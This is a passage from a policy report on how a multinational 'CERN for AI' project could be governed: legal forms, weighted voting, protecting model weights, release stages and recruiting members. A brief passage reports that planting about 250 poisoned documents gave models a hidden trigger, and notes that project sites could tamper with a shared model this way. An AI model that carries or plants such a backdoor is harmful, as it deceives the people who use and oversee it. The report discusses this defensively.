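| Consortium based on a contract | Weeks or months | Each partner, for its own part | Each partner's own rules | As the contract provides |

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* opened for signature in July 1953 and came into force in September 1954, so ratification alone took more than a year. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government. If a research programme ends in deficit, the countries taking part cover the shortfall in proportion to their contributions.

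The convention also lets CERN and its member states agree on legal immunities. Immunity protects a laboratory from pressure by its host country, but if an AI project had it and the project's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital might be unable to sue in an ordinary court. One of the main arguments for government involvement is that developers don't bear the full consequences of harming outsiders, so a treaty for an AI project ought to provide for compensation.

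CERN's convention barred members from leaving during its first seven years, according to LawReader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, an online copy of the text. That period ended in 1961 and doesn't start again for new members, although the Centre for Future Generations reads the rule as committing each member for at least seven years. The CERN Council can still set a minimum period for a particular programme. A new AI project would need its own minimum period, because a large member that left after a year could take away the money for the next set of chips.

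Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, shows how governments can use a company for sensitive technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed on the arrangement in a 1970 treaty. Today the British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German energy companies own the rest. The company hires and sells much as other companies do, while a committee of the three governments supervises security and exports. An AI company could work the same way, but with a treaty it would lose some of the speed that makes a company attractive.

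A consortium is the easiest legal form to set up, but it gives the coordinator the least control. OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners, for example, each keep their own staff. If one partner falls behind, the coordinator can complain or withhold money but can't replace the partner's engineers. That may be good enough for a research programme, but not for a cluster worth billions of euros, which needs an owner.

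### The case for a joint undertaking

The Centre for Future Generations prefers a joint undertaking, a legal body that the EU sets up under Article 187 of its treaty to run a research programme with partners. The Centre wanted a form that could pay competitive salaries, accept public and private money, sell products, share the benefits, remain under public control, admit non-EU countries and start quickly. It asked The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to compare six existing institutions. A joint undertaking fitted best, while a treaty organisation would take too long.

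The main evidence for speed is that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the European Commission proposed it. But the Commission managed EuroHPC's affairs for almost two years after its creation, until September 2020. Governments can sometimes reach a treaty quickly too. The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation discussed below, signed interim agreements two years after the United States passed the law that started the process.

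Hiring is a bigger problem. The European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023, after failing to meet its recruitment target. The Centre says EuroHPC adopted its restrictive hiring rules voluntarily and that a new joint undertaking could avoid them. But those rules are in the EU regulation that governs EuroHPC, so its managers can't drop them. Ministers would have to write different rules for an AI project, and some might object to the Centre's budget of €500,000 a year per employee because their own officials earn far less.

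A joint undertaking can also do only what its regulation permits, so the EU had to amend EuroHPC's regulation before EuroHPC could support the Gigafactories. The amendment took less than a year, which is fast for legislation, but an AI project might need a new power every year.

Non-EU countries can join through their association with EU research programmes. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists 37 participating states on the joint undertaking's governing board, so at least ten are outside the EU. The Centre for Future Generations wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada to be founders of its project, with full voting rights.

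These countries could vote on the project's board, but they would have no vote on the regulation that created the project, because only EU institutions can adopt or amend EU law. The EU might change the project's purpose over the objections of a British government that had paid billions. At CERN, by contrast, every member has to accept an amendment in writing before it takes effect. A joint undertaking therefore suits a European project with outside partners better than it suits a partnership of equals.

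### Full members, partial members and Switzerland

The Centre for Future Generations proposes two tiers of membership. Full members would pay substantially more, vote, and have access to models with the highest security. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. An existing member would guide each applicant through joining, an idea borrowed from a digital trade agreement that includes Singapore. Major changes, including changes to the rules for expansion, could require a supermajority of all full members and a separate supermajority of the founders.

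The second vote would protect the original mission but leave later members permanently junior, even if they paid more than some founders. The rules for expulsion are less controversial. The Centre suggests that the project first suspend a member's votes or restrict its access, and expel it only for serious breaches such as passing on technology without permission. CERN can expel a member that fails to meet its obligations if two-thirds of all members agree. A country expelled from an AI project would keep the knowledge its engineers had gained, so the threat of expulsion works best before a member has received anything sensitive.

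Switzerland would be an obvious full member, but its relations with the EU have made its place uncertain. Talks on a general agreement with the EU collapsed in 2021. In early 2025, the Commission told Swissinfo that its CERN for AI was normally for EU countries, and the Swiss government said there were no concrete discussions about taking part. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, said the decision would be purely political.

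Relations have since improved. In October 2025 Switzerland joined the EU's AI Factory network with a meteorology centre called HEARTS, according to GGBA's *Switzerland joins European AI Factory network with new “HEARTS” antenna* (2025). The next month Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement making Switzerland an associate of the EU's research and digital programmes, according to *Status update* (2025) from SERI, the Swiss research secretariat. In December SERI added that Swiss researchers had gained full access to the strategic calls for 2026 and 2027, including those on AI. The EU can exclude outsiders from these calls.

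But the agreement applies only provisionally. According to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), it will come into force once a much wider package of Swiss–EU treaties has been ratified. The current EU programmes also end in 2027, so Switzerland would have to agree on terms for their successors. Switzerland now has a plausible legal route into a joint undertaking, but a dispute over an unrelated part of the package could close it again.

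### How the Centre's project would approve a larger model

The Centre for Future Generations would put politicians in charge of strategy and leave daily management to the staff, as the European Space Agency does. It proposes four main bodies:

- The Member Representative Board has one political representative from each country, and perhaps one from the European Commission to break ties. It appoints the executive director and makes the biggest decisions.
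- The Mission Alignment Board consists of independent experts who audit whether the project is keeping to its purpose, and who publish part of their findings.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board consists of independent experts who advise on larger models and on releases, and who audit safety and security.
- The executive director runs the project, appoints the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations, and can overrule them.

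Suppose the director of research wants to train a model with ten times as much computing as the last one. The Centre doesn't describe such a case from start to finish, but the duties it assigns suggest this sequence:

1. The director of research presents the plan, with an assessment from the experts who follow that research programme.
2. The executive director decides whether to support it, after hearing from the other directors about chips, cost and security.
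3. The Scaling and Deployment Board checks the plan against the project's Safety and Security Framework, which says what protection each level of ability requires. If the new model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the framework could demand stronger protection against theft.
4. The Mission Alignment Board checks whether the plan triggers a change in the project's own governance. It keeps a list of such triggers, the Responsible Governance Plan, so that members don't have to invent new controls in a crisis.
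5. The Member Representative Board votes. A major decision needs a weighted supermajority, in which votes depend partly on each country's investment.
6. If the vote passes, the executive director starts the run and reports to the Member Representative Board every quarter.

One strength of this procedure is that the experts report directly to the politicians, so the executive director can't hide an unwelcome warning. Another is that the politicians don't have to supervise every experiment.

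The process is weakest at the start, because the Member Representative Board votes on "significant" scaling decisions and an ambitious director could describe a large run as a routine extension of the last one. The founders could prevent this by requiring a vote on any run above a fixed threshold, such as three times the computing used in any previous run. They would also need to specify who can stop a run that has already started. A 100-day run could be almost over by the next quarterly report, and the expert boards can only advise. The power to suspend training for a few days would give these boards more influence without letting them manage the project.

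### Should companies vote?

Companies could advise the Centre for Future Generations' project but not vote on its decisions. This rule makes sense because a company that sells AI models would have a conflict of interest in a vote on whether the project should train a rival model, as would a chip company in a vote on buying more chips. Voters also can't remove a company's board for making a bad decision, as they can a government.

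The case for giving companies a vote is that they may contribute much of what the project needs. A company that hands over its methods will want some protection if the members later decide to publish them. Companies also know things that officials don't, and politicians can ignore advice more easily than a vote. EuroHPC, the legal model for the Centre's project, gives three private members seats on its governing board, so companies would have less formal influence in the project than they have in EuroHPC.

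The United States took part in Intelsat through COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created and that also managed the satellite system in its first years. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), telecommunications companies chose six of COMSAT's 15 directors, public shareholders chose six, and the president appointed three. The system worked, but COMSAT was both a voting member and a contractor, and the other members later took the management away from it.

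Contracts can probably address the companies' most reasonable concern. For example, a company could reserve the right to approve any publication of its own trade secrets, without having a vote on whether to train a larger model.

### One country, one vote

Every member state has one vote in the CERN Council, whatever it pays. A simple majority decides most questions. Appointing a director-general or starting a major new programme takes two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new member takes unanimity. A country that falls about two years behind with its payments normally loses its vote. Members can opt out of some programmes, and those that do don't pay for them and usually can't vote on them.

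This works well for particle physics, partly because members rarely have opposing interests in the result. In an AI project they might disagree about military use, risk and who gets the model first.

The earlier cost example shows how much the voting rule matters. Its five countries pay 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the budget. Suppose each country's share of the votes equals its share of the budget, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. Nine combinations of countries can then pass a proposal, and the last column shows, for each country, how many of the nine would fail if it changed sides.

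| Member | Share of votes | Can it block a proposal alone? | Combinations that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| B | 25% | No | 5 of 9 |
| C | 15% | No | 3 of 9 |
| D | 12% | No | 3 of 9 |
| E | 8% | No | 1 of 9 |

A can block any decision because the other four have only 60% of the votes. But A and B can't pass one by themselves, since they have only 65%. C pays a quarter more than D but has no more influence. E's vote changes the outcome only when A and B vote for a proposal and C and D both vote against it.

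If each member has one vote, a two-thirds majority requires four of the five votes. A can no longer block a proposal alone, but any two members can. D and E, which together pay a fifth of the budget, could stop a training run that the other three wanted. A would be unlikely to pay €4 billion a year on those terms.

Requiring both two-thirds of the money and two-thirds of the members makes blocking easier, because A could still block alone and so could any two of the others. A cap on votes is more promising. If no country could have more than 30 votes, A's total would fall from 40 to 30 and the overall total from 100 to 90. The other four would have exactly two-thirds of the votes and could outvote A if they all agreed.

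The right threshold also depends on what happens when a vote fails. If a vote to train a larger model fails, the project continues with the model it has, but if a vote to stop a dangerous run fails, the run continues. A project could therefore require two-thirds of the votes to start a large run but let one-third suspend it for a month. Brundage worries that a member with a secret AI project of its own could use its votes to slow the others down, so the suspension would need a time limit.

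### Intelsat as a model for AI

Weighted voting has worked at Intelsat, for a technology with great commercial value. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, considers Intelsat in some respects a better model than CERN for an international AI project, because most people will use AI for commercial purposes.

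Intelsat based votes on each country's expected use of the system, which it estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. But 14 types of important decision required another 12.5% on top of the American share, so the United States needed support from at least some European members. For decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then pass these decisions with their votes, and Europe could only delay them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

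The allies accepted American control because it was temporary. Under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no country could have more than 40% of the votes. A new assembly gave each country one vote, while votes or seats in two other bodies depended on use of the system. Intelsat had already achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

An AI project might have more trouble keeping such a promise. The United States could accept shared control of satellites because armed forces built their own systems for secret messages and the most important technical choices came early. If AI keeps becoming more powerful, the leading country will have more to lose each time it gives up votes. The founders would need to set the date and the new shares at the start, while the other countries still had something to bargain with.

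*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a tentative note in which Forethought (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules, divides the shares of a new organisation as follows:

| Shareholders | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 15% in total |
| All countries that follow the project's rules, including non-members | 10% |
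| Later members and companies, which buy their shares | 23% |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, which the United States holds by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting its basic values, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies receive profits but no votes.

The United States could meet the first of those two conditions alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, it would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the second condition, which requires at least five other founders to agree with the United States, would then limit American power. Forethought's list of major decisions also leaves out training a larger model. A general policy on scaling would need two-thirds of the votes, but the United States could decide on each run within that policy.

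Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, make the more radical proposal that one highly secure laboratory in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, should be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would order cloud companies to refuse any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed outside. All countries could join and share the benefits, but only a few carefully vetted people would see the most sensitive research. A network of fewer than ten laboratories is a possible alternative, but it would be somewhat less secure.

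That limit now looks very low. Apertus, the Swiss model, took about six times that many calculations to train, so the rule would have banned a university project that was never near the frontier. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that the laboratory build a more capable model only after proving the previous one safe, but they give no voting rule and don't say who would judge the proof. That judgement would be especially important because the laboratory would have a legal monopoly.

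### Concentration of power

An institution that controlled the only frontier models could gain enormous economic and military power, with no competitor able to check it. Forethought lists abuse of power as one drawback of an international project compared with regulated private companies, but thinks a project run by several democracies would be safer than one run by the United States alone.

Brundage replies that a project can keep AI capabilities in one place and still spread control over their use. CERN does this with its accelerators, and many countries do it with electricity companies, which may have a local monopoly but must serve everyone. He suggests that higher-stakes decisions should need approval from more groups, just as an amendment to the US Constitution needs approval from the states as well as Congress. He would also add public consultation and choose some decision-makers by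 lottery.

These measures would help against gradual abuse. A director who wanted to secretly change the model's values would have to deceive several independent groups, and citizens chosen by lot are hard to bribe in advance. The measures would also slow the project, and Brundage admits that it could become an ineffective bureaucracy. He wants serious discussion beforehand about how members would close it if that happened.

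Voting rules work only if the people in the building obey the vote, which is doubtful if the host government wants the model for itself. Governments sometimes take control of technology on their territory. In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, although it suspended the order two months later. A treaty could declare an AI laboratory's premises inviolable, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might break the treaty.

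Forethought proposes two safeguards against this danger, since half of its project's computing would be in the United States. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

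Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than one in use. Chips need usable weights to train or run a model, so a host that seized the data centre while they were doing so might be able to copy the weights. If one leader can use the kill switches alone, a single hostile or careless government can shut down the whole project. If several leaders have to act together, the host may cut the connection first. A host that lost the weights would still have the chips and many of the engineers, so it could train a replacement.

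Spreading the computers over several countries is probably a better protection, though only a partial one. In ordinary data-parallel training and in DiLoCo, every site has a complete copy of the model. A host that seized its own site would therefore get the whole model, but it wouldn't have a monopoly, because the other members would still have their copies and the rest of the chips. This works only if no country has most of the computing power and the other members can continue without the host. Those conditions would be realistic for a partnership of medium-sized countries, but much less so for a project with half its chips in the United States and American companies doing the work.

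Brundage's reply is therefore reasonably convincing for a project with several hosts of similar size. But if one host dominated, the other members' votes would count only as long as that host chose to respect them.

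## How the models are protected and who may use them

A member that loses a vote can still benefit if its engineers copy the model, so the voting rules depend on security. Any promise about who may use a finished model also depends on security, because a project can't restrict access to a model that has leaked.

### What there is to steal

The weights are the main target for theft because they hold the result of everything the project spends on data, chips and experiments. RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that to use a stolen model without restrictions, a thief also needs only the model's structure, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power to run it, which costs little compared with training. Weights are easier to guard than most secrets, because they take up terabytes, which makes copying them conspicuous, and most staff can work with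 them through software that never shows the whole file. Even so, RAND counts one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

Training methods are harder to protect. They exist in source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an engineer can give some of them away in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The report lists 44 ways to attack them and proposes a separate security scale. Someone who steals a method still has to pay for a training run, but may save money on that run and every later one.

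Members' health records and other sensitive data also need protection, including whatever the model has memorised of them.

An attacker may prefer to alter the model rather than steal it. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding only about 250 documents to the training data. In a multi-site project, any site that supplies data or weight updates could tamper with the shared model in a similar way.

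The models need protection from insiders as well as from foreign intelligence services and criminals. An employee already has access, a member government might want a private copy for its armed forces, and a chip or cloud supplier controls equipment that its customers can't fully inspect. Defences meant to keep outsiders out do little against these insiders.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each could probably stop. Juijn and colleagues summarise the levels and give a rough budget for each kind of attack:

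| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | $1,000 |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | Most of those hackers' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

For level 5, the claim is only that the defences "could plausibly" work. A billion-dollar budget for stealing a model is slightly less than the estimated cost of the leading training run of 2026, so a government that wanted a frontier model might think the theft worth the money.

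Level 5 is still mostly a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has started to turn it into detailed requirements. Its June version contains 43 controls and aims for protection against nation states by 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to prepare. In the United States, guidance from the government standards agency NIST, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), was still a first public draft in July. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for the American government to pay for a crash programme that would also cover tampering and sabotage. A partnership without the United States would have to run its own programme or hope the Americans shared their results.

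Finished models may be easier to protect than models in training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 data centers that would only run models for users. They would divide their computers into isolated parts and use "data diodes", which let data through in only one direction. RAND thinks they could be built now with proven technology.

### What another site adds

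A thief needs to breach only one site to steal the weights, so the project's secrecy is at best as good as that of its weakest site. If five sites each hold a copy and each has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year is almost 10%. If one site is careless and its own chance is 10%, the total rises to 17%. These percentages are invented, and the totals are correct only if thefts at different sites are independent, which they wouldn't be if all five sites ran the same faulty software.

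Keeping copies of the model at five sites makes the project harder to stop. A power failure, a court order or a seizure in one country leaves the other four sites running with their own copies, so members keep their access, although the extra copies make the model harder to keep secret. That drawback hardly matters for a project that intends to publish its weights, since, as RAND notes, there is no value in guarding copies of a public model.

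Fast links between sites can make a model easier to steal. A data centre that only runs a model to answer questions can limit how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to send out the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model. Sites that train a model together can't use such a limit because they have to exchange data too quickly. Five European hubs would need links of 100 terabits per second for ordinary data-parallel training, and these could carry the same model in less than a fifth of a second.

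Encryption protects data as it travels between sites, but the equipment at both ends has to decrypt it. It is unclear whether engineers can secure these links to level 5. If they can't, staff would have to carry large transfers on physical storage, which would rule out most training across distant sites. Low-communication training might help, because the sites would exchange known amounts of data on a schedule and an unexpected transfer would stand out.

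Each new nationality on the staff adds another agency that vets people by its own standards, and possibly a law that obliges citizens to help their country's intelligence service. The members could agree on one vetting standard and inspect each other's sites, though some governments would dislike both. Mixed teams also make it harder for a government to misuse the model secretly, because it would have to hide the misuse from foreign staff. Brundage wants outsiders to be confident that nobody can remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. One way to start would be to require staff from two countries to approve every transfer of the weights.

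### Two security tiers

Juijn and colleagues would divide the project's work into two tiers. The lower tier, at levels 1 and 2, would contain most of the research, including work on how models reason and on practical applications, and private companies could take part. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would hold models whose abilities pass a risk threshold, as well as sensitive work on cyber defence. It would also include a unit that collects reports of AI dangers from companies and governments. They want this unit to be independent of the regulators so that companies have less reason to withhold reports.

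In the upper tier, security for model weights and networks would start at level 3, with restricted storage, inspections for intruders, and decoy systems to catch them. Staff vetting would be at level 4 and include occasional integrity tests. A government that wanted upper-tier research would itself have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

The starting security level looks too low by the plan's own reasoning. Juijn and colleagues expect a project worth billions of euros to attract attackers with budgets of up to about $10 million, and stopping them should take at least level 4. They do foresee raising the upper tier to level 5 later. Level 3 may be all that a new organisation can manage in its first year or two, but it should then wait before training any model whose theft it couldn't accept.

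### Keeping knowledge apart inside the project

Brundage would go further and test whether the project could separate knowledge among its own staff. People who worked on the first stage of training might not learn the latest methods for reinforcement learning, and vice versa. This would limit the "blast radius" of a leak, since a defector could reveal only part of the training method. The separation would matter most if outside developers had plenty of chips and lacked only the methods.

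Limiting what researchers know about each other's work could seriously hinder research. Improvements to one part of a model often depend on the details of another, and good researchers like to know what their colleagues are doing. Brundage expects cultural problems and accepts that the idea may prove unworkable. If it does, the project would have to rely on having more computing power than anyone else. That might be enough for a merger of the leading American companies, but a partnership of medium-sized countries would have no such lead.

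Separation also makes the project harder to trust, because employees can report only wrongdoing they can see. If only a small group knows how the model's goals were set, nobody outside it can contradict the director's account of them. Brundage wants clear rules about who may know what and who may change the model's behaviour, strong channels for whistleblowers, and the removal of leaders if necessary. He also warns that too much secrecy would deprive the engineers of outside criticism.

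The Centre for Future Generations takes a similar approach. Under its proposal, staff would share information by default, and a team that hid information without a clear security reason could lose its programme. It might be difficult to apply both rules together, since a team with embarrassing information would presumably call it sensitive to avoid sharing it.

### American chips

A project without its own computers would have to rent them, most likely from an American cloud company. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign owner could read the project's data and methods, plant weaknesses, alter the model's behaviour, or cut off access in a political dispute. They would accept some renting at first, and they add that the risk may fall if better chip security lets customers check what the owner is doing. But current commercial chip designs generally don't guard against someone who can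 open the machine, such as the data centre's owner or the government of the country it is in.

Even a project that owned its chips would depend on the manufacturer for software updates and spare parts. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, and a cluster that couldn't get new chips would fall behind the frontier sooner.

American policy can also treat members of the same project differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including Poland and Switzerland but not Germany or France. A project with hubs in Germany and Poland might have been able to expand only the German one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

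Brundage suggests that location trackers and tamper-proof identification in chips could make exporters more willing to sell, which would help countries that Washington doesn't fully trust. Washington would also know where the project's chips were, which members seeking independence might not welcome. Abecassis and colleagues say the alternative is to invest in domestic chip-making at the same time, but that is a separate and very expensive effort.

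### Three stages of release

For its most advanced models, the Centre for Future Generations proposes three forms of access, which become stricter as the models become more dangerous:

| Stage | What users get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone may download the weights | The risk of publishing them is acceptable |
| Licence | Qualified firms receive the weights in return for funding, and sell services based on them | Publication would be too dangerous, for instance because the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
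| Hosted service | The project runs the model itself and users send it requests | The model passes a threshold for extreme security concerns |

The experts and government representatives described in the previous section would decide which stage applies.

Small firms and universities lose most when the project moves from open release to licences. They can no longer download, inspect and change the newest model, and most would have to buy access from a licensed company. Governments outside the project lose the chance to run their own copy, which nobody else could have switched off.

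Moving to a hosted service hurts the licensed companies, which may have built a business on running the model and would now depend on the project's product team. Their customers would have to send data to the project, which a hospital or defence ministry might not be able to do. The project would also have to become good at customer service. The Centre would rather avoid hosting models itself and expects to do so only in rare cases.

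A published model stays at the first stage for good, whatever researchers later discover about it. Under a licence, the project can at least require firms to delete their copies, although it would have trouble proving that they had. That is a strong reason to begin with a hosted service when the tests are inconclusive, and to relax the rules later if nothing goes wrong. The Centre describes only moving towards stricter control.

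The project would also have a financial reason to restrict its models. It would earn little from open models and some money from licences, and the Centre thinks a hosted service could bring in more than the programmes need. Setting the thresholds before anyone knows how much a model is worth would make it harder for the project to call a model dangerous just because restricting it would be profitable.

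In 2024, Juijn and colleagues thought that current models were probably safe to publish. Abecassis and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model might help someone make weapons. A frontier model trained today would therefore probably be closed from the start. If private companies published equally good models, keeping the project's model closed would protect very little. In that case, Juijn and colleagues suggest that the project build on those open models and spend less on training its own from scratch.

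### Licences for members or access for everyone

Abecassis and colleagues leave it to the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, publish them, or combine these methods. The Blueprint assumes licensing only as an illustration. All members might have the same licensing rights, or their rights might depend on how much they contribute.

Giving members rights in proportion to their contributions is difficult because a model can't be divided into shares. In the earlier example with five members, the smallest, E, could instead receive 8% of the project's capacity for running models, or 8% of the licence income. If E's hospitals adopted AI faster than the other members' hospitals, E would soon run out of capacity and have to buy more.

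Brundage thinks about access for the whole world, since everyone bears the risk. He describes five forms, which could exist side by side:

- The project uses its most capable model to solve problems in fields such as medicine and shares the results.
- People everywhere get remote access to that model, perhaps with a limit on how much they use it.
- They get more generous remote access to weaker versions.
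- Secure data centres around the world run models locally, which helps when answers have to arrive quickly.
- The project publishes the weights of weaker models and perhaps, one day, of the strongest.

The Centre's rules depend mainly on how dangerous a model is, while the Blueprint's depend on who paid for it. Brundage's plan offers something even to a country that paid nothing. A project could combine these approaches by publishing a small version, licensing a medium one and hosting the largest for remote use. However, generous remote access would make distillation easier, so the project would need to limit use.

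### Who owns the methods

A company that patents an invention must publish how it works, and in return gets exclusive rights for up to about 20 years. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers mostly prefer trade secrets because they don't want to reveal important technical details. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but it loses its protection once it becomes generally known, and rivals may legally discover the same thing independently. A project that shared its methods with a dozen governments could destroy their value as trade secrets even if no one stole them.

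The Blueprint therefore calls for an agreement that protects what companies already own and shares what the partners develop together, including secrets. Suppose a company brings a method for filtering training data, and a joint team makes it work in 20 languages. The company could reasonably keep the original and license it to the project, while the project owns the improvement. But the improvement may be useless without the original, so the licence has to continue even if the company leaves.

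Nobody registers trade secrets, so the partners may later disagree about who knew what beforehand. Each company could deposit a sealed and dated description of its methods with a neutral third party before joining. This would require writing down some of its most valuable secrets, so the company would want to be sure that the third party's security was at least as good as its own.

The Centre for Future Generations would also give companies partial rights to the results of programmes they supported with money, staff or data. The contract would need to define "partial". A drug company might get the exclusive right to use a new method in medicine for three years, while the project could still use it in other fields. A right to veto publication would be much worse for everyone else.

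### When rivals pool their work

Competition law may forbid some of this sharing. Brundage, who says he is not a lawyer, points out that American antitrust law has no exception for safety. EU law bans anticompetitive agreements between companies, but allows some that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. Joint research by competitors can qualify for an automatic exemption when their combined market share is no more than 25%. The leading AI companies would probably exceed that share and have to justify their cooperation case by case. American courts also weigh the benefits of joint research against its harms, and companies that notify the authorities in advance face lower damages if they lose a lawsuit.

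The legal risk depends on what the companies share or agree to do. Telling a rival about a security flaw is unlikely to cause trouble, but agreeing to delay new models is much riskier because it resembles an agreement to limit supply, even if the companies have good reasons. Engineers who exchange safety results should therefore not discuss prices, customers or launch dates. Brundage also suggests a joint data centre in which companies share the power supply and guards but keep separate chips, which would protect competition and trade secrets.

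A public project that hires its own staff would avoid many of these problems, and governments could pass a law authorising or requiring particular kinds of cooperation. But if only three large companies passed the security checks for a licence, they could charge everyone else high prices for a model that taxpayers had funded. The project would need to publish its criteria and help smaller firms meet them, perhaps by renting them space in a secure data centre.

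### Three requests for the same model

Suppose the project has trained a large model that is unusually good at chemistry. Tests suggest that publishing it would be too dangerous, so the project offers licences. It receives requests from a medical software company in B, which pays a quarter of the budget, from a bank in a country that isn't a member, and from a university in A. The table shows what each might get under rules like the Centre's, with Brundage's ideas for researchers:

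| Applicant | If the model were open | With licences | If the project hosted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in B | Downloads the weights | Receives the weights if it qualifies | Sends requests to the project |
| Bank in a non-member country | Downloads the weights | Buys a service from a licensed firm | Sends requests if the members allow it |
| University in A | Downloads the weights | Studies the model under supervision | Studies it under stricter supervision |

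B's contribution doesn't entitle the company to the weights. The project first checks who owns the company, because the Centre would refuse even one from a full member country if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government. The company must then show that it can protect the model. With 40 employees and no guarded data centre, it would probably do better to buy the service from a larger licensed firm. It could still build its product, but the larger firm would take part of the profit.

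A bank in a non-member country that wants the model only to answer customers' letters could not get the weights, although the Centre would let businesses from such countries join particular programmes under strict security rules. A licensed firm could instead sell the bank access to the model with its chemistry capabilities blocked. The bank's government may worry that the members could cut off this service in a dispute. The country would then have the same kind of dependence that the members had joined the project to escape.

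The university wants to find out why the model sometimes gives false answers about medicines, which requires access to the model's internals. Brundage suggests special interfaces or research at the project's own site, so the researchers could run their experiments without having their own copy of the weights. They may also be able to do much of the work on an older model in the lower tier. The project would want to read their paper before publication, in case it explained how to make something dangerous. It should have a fixed period, such as 60 days, to ask for specific cuts, and an independent panel should settle any dispute, because the project might otherwise suppress a finding that was merely embarrassing.

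## How countries and companies could be brought to join

A government will pay for a shared AI project only if it expects to gain more by joining than by staying out and believes enough others will pay too. CERN's founders met both conditions in the early 1950s, but the Baruch Plan, an American proposal a few years earlier for international control of atomic energy, met neither.

### How CERN's founders reached agreement

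CERN's official history starts with Louis de Broglie's proposal of December 1949. Seifert gives most of the credit to Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who wanted a project big enough to stop his colleagues leaving for richer laboratories in the United States. Seifert calls his account a patchwork of inferences from about 20 hours of research, so his claims about motives are less certain than the dates.

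In his account, the governments wanted different things. France had nuclear ambitions, the Nordic countries had a similar plan led by Niels Bohr, and Britain doubted that the laboratory was the best use of its money. The United States never became a member, but American officials liked the idea of a European laboratory without nuclear reactors because it would tie West Germany to its neighbours, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and produce science that Americans could use. The American physicist Isidor Rabi put a resolution to UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, in June 1950. Amaldi and Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science division, then travelled around Europe persuading governments and scientists.

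Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in early 1952. Britain held back until the full convention was ready in 1953. After de Broglie's proposal, it took more than two years for any government to sign anything and nearly four and a half years to reach ratification.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the system was working.

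The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order: countries would ban and destroy their nuclear weapons first and agree on controls later. The American plan would have required Soviet leaders to admit inspectors and stop their own programme while the United States still had the bomb. The United States, in turn, would have had to disarm under the Soviet plan without knowing whether anyone else was building one. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, so a better sequence might not have helped.

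Brundage accepts that a CERN for AI resembles the Baruch Plan and might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences. AI began in private companies rather than in a military programme, so the people involved have different interests and habits. The AI supply chain is also unusually concentrated. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that advanced chip factories need.

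| Condition | CERN | Baruch Plan | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
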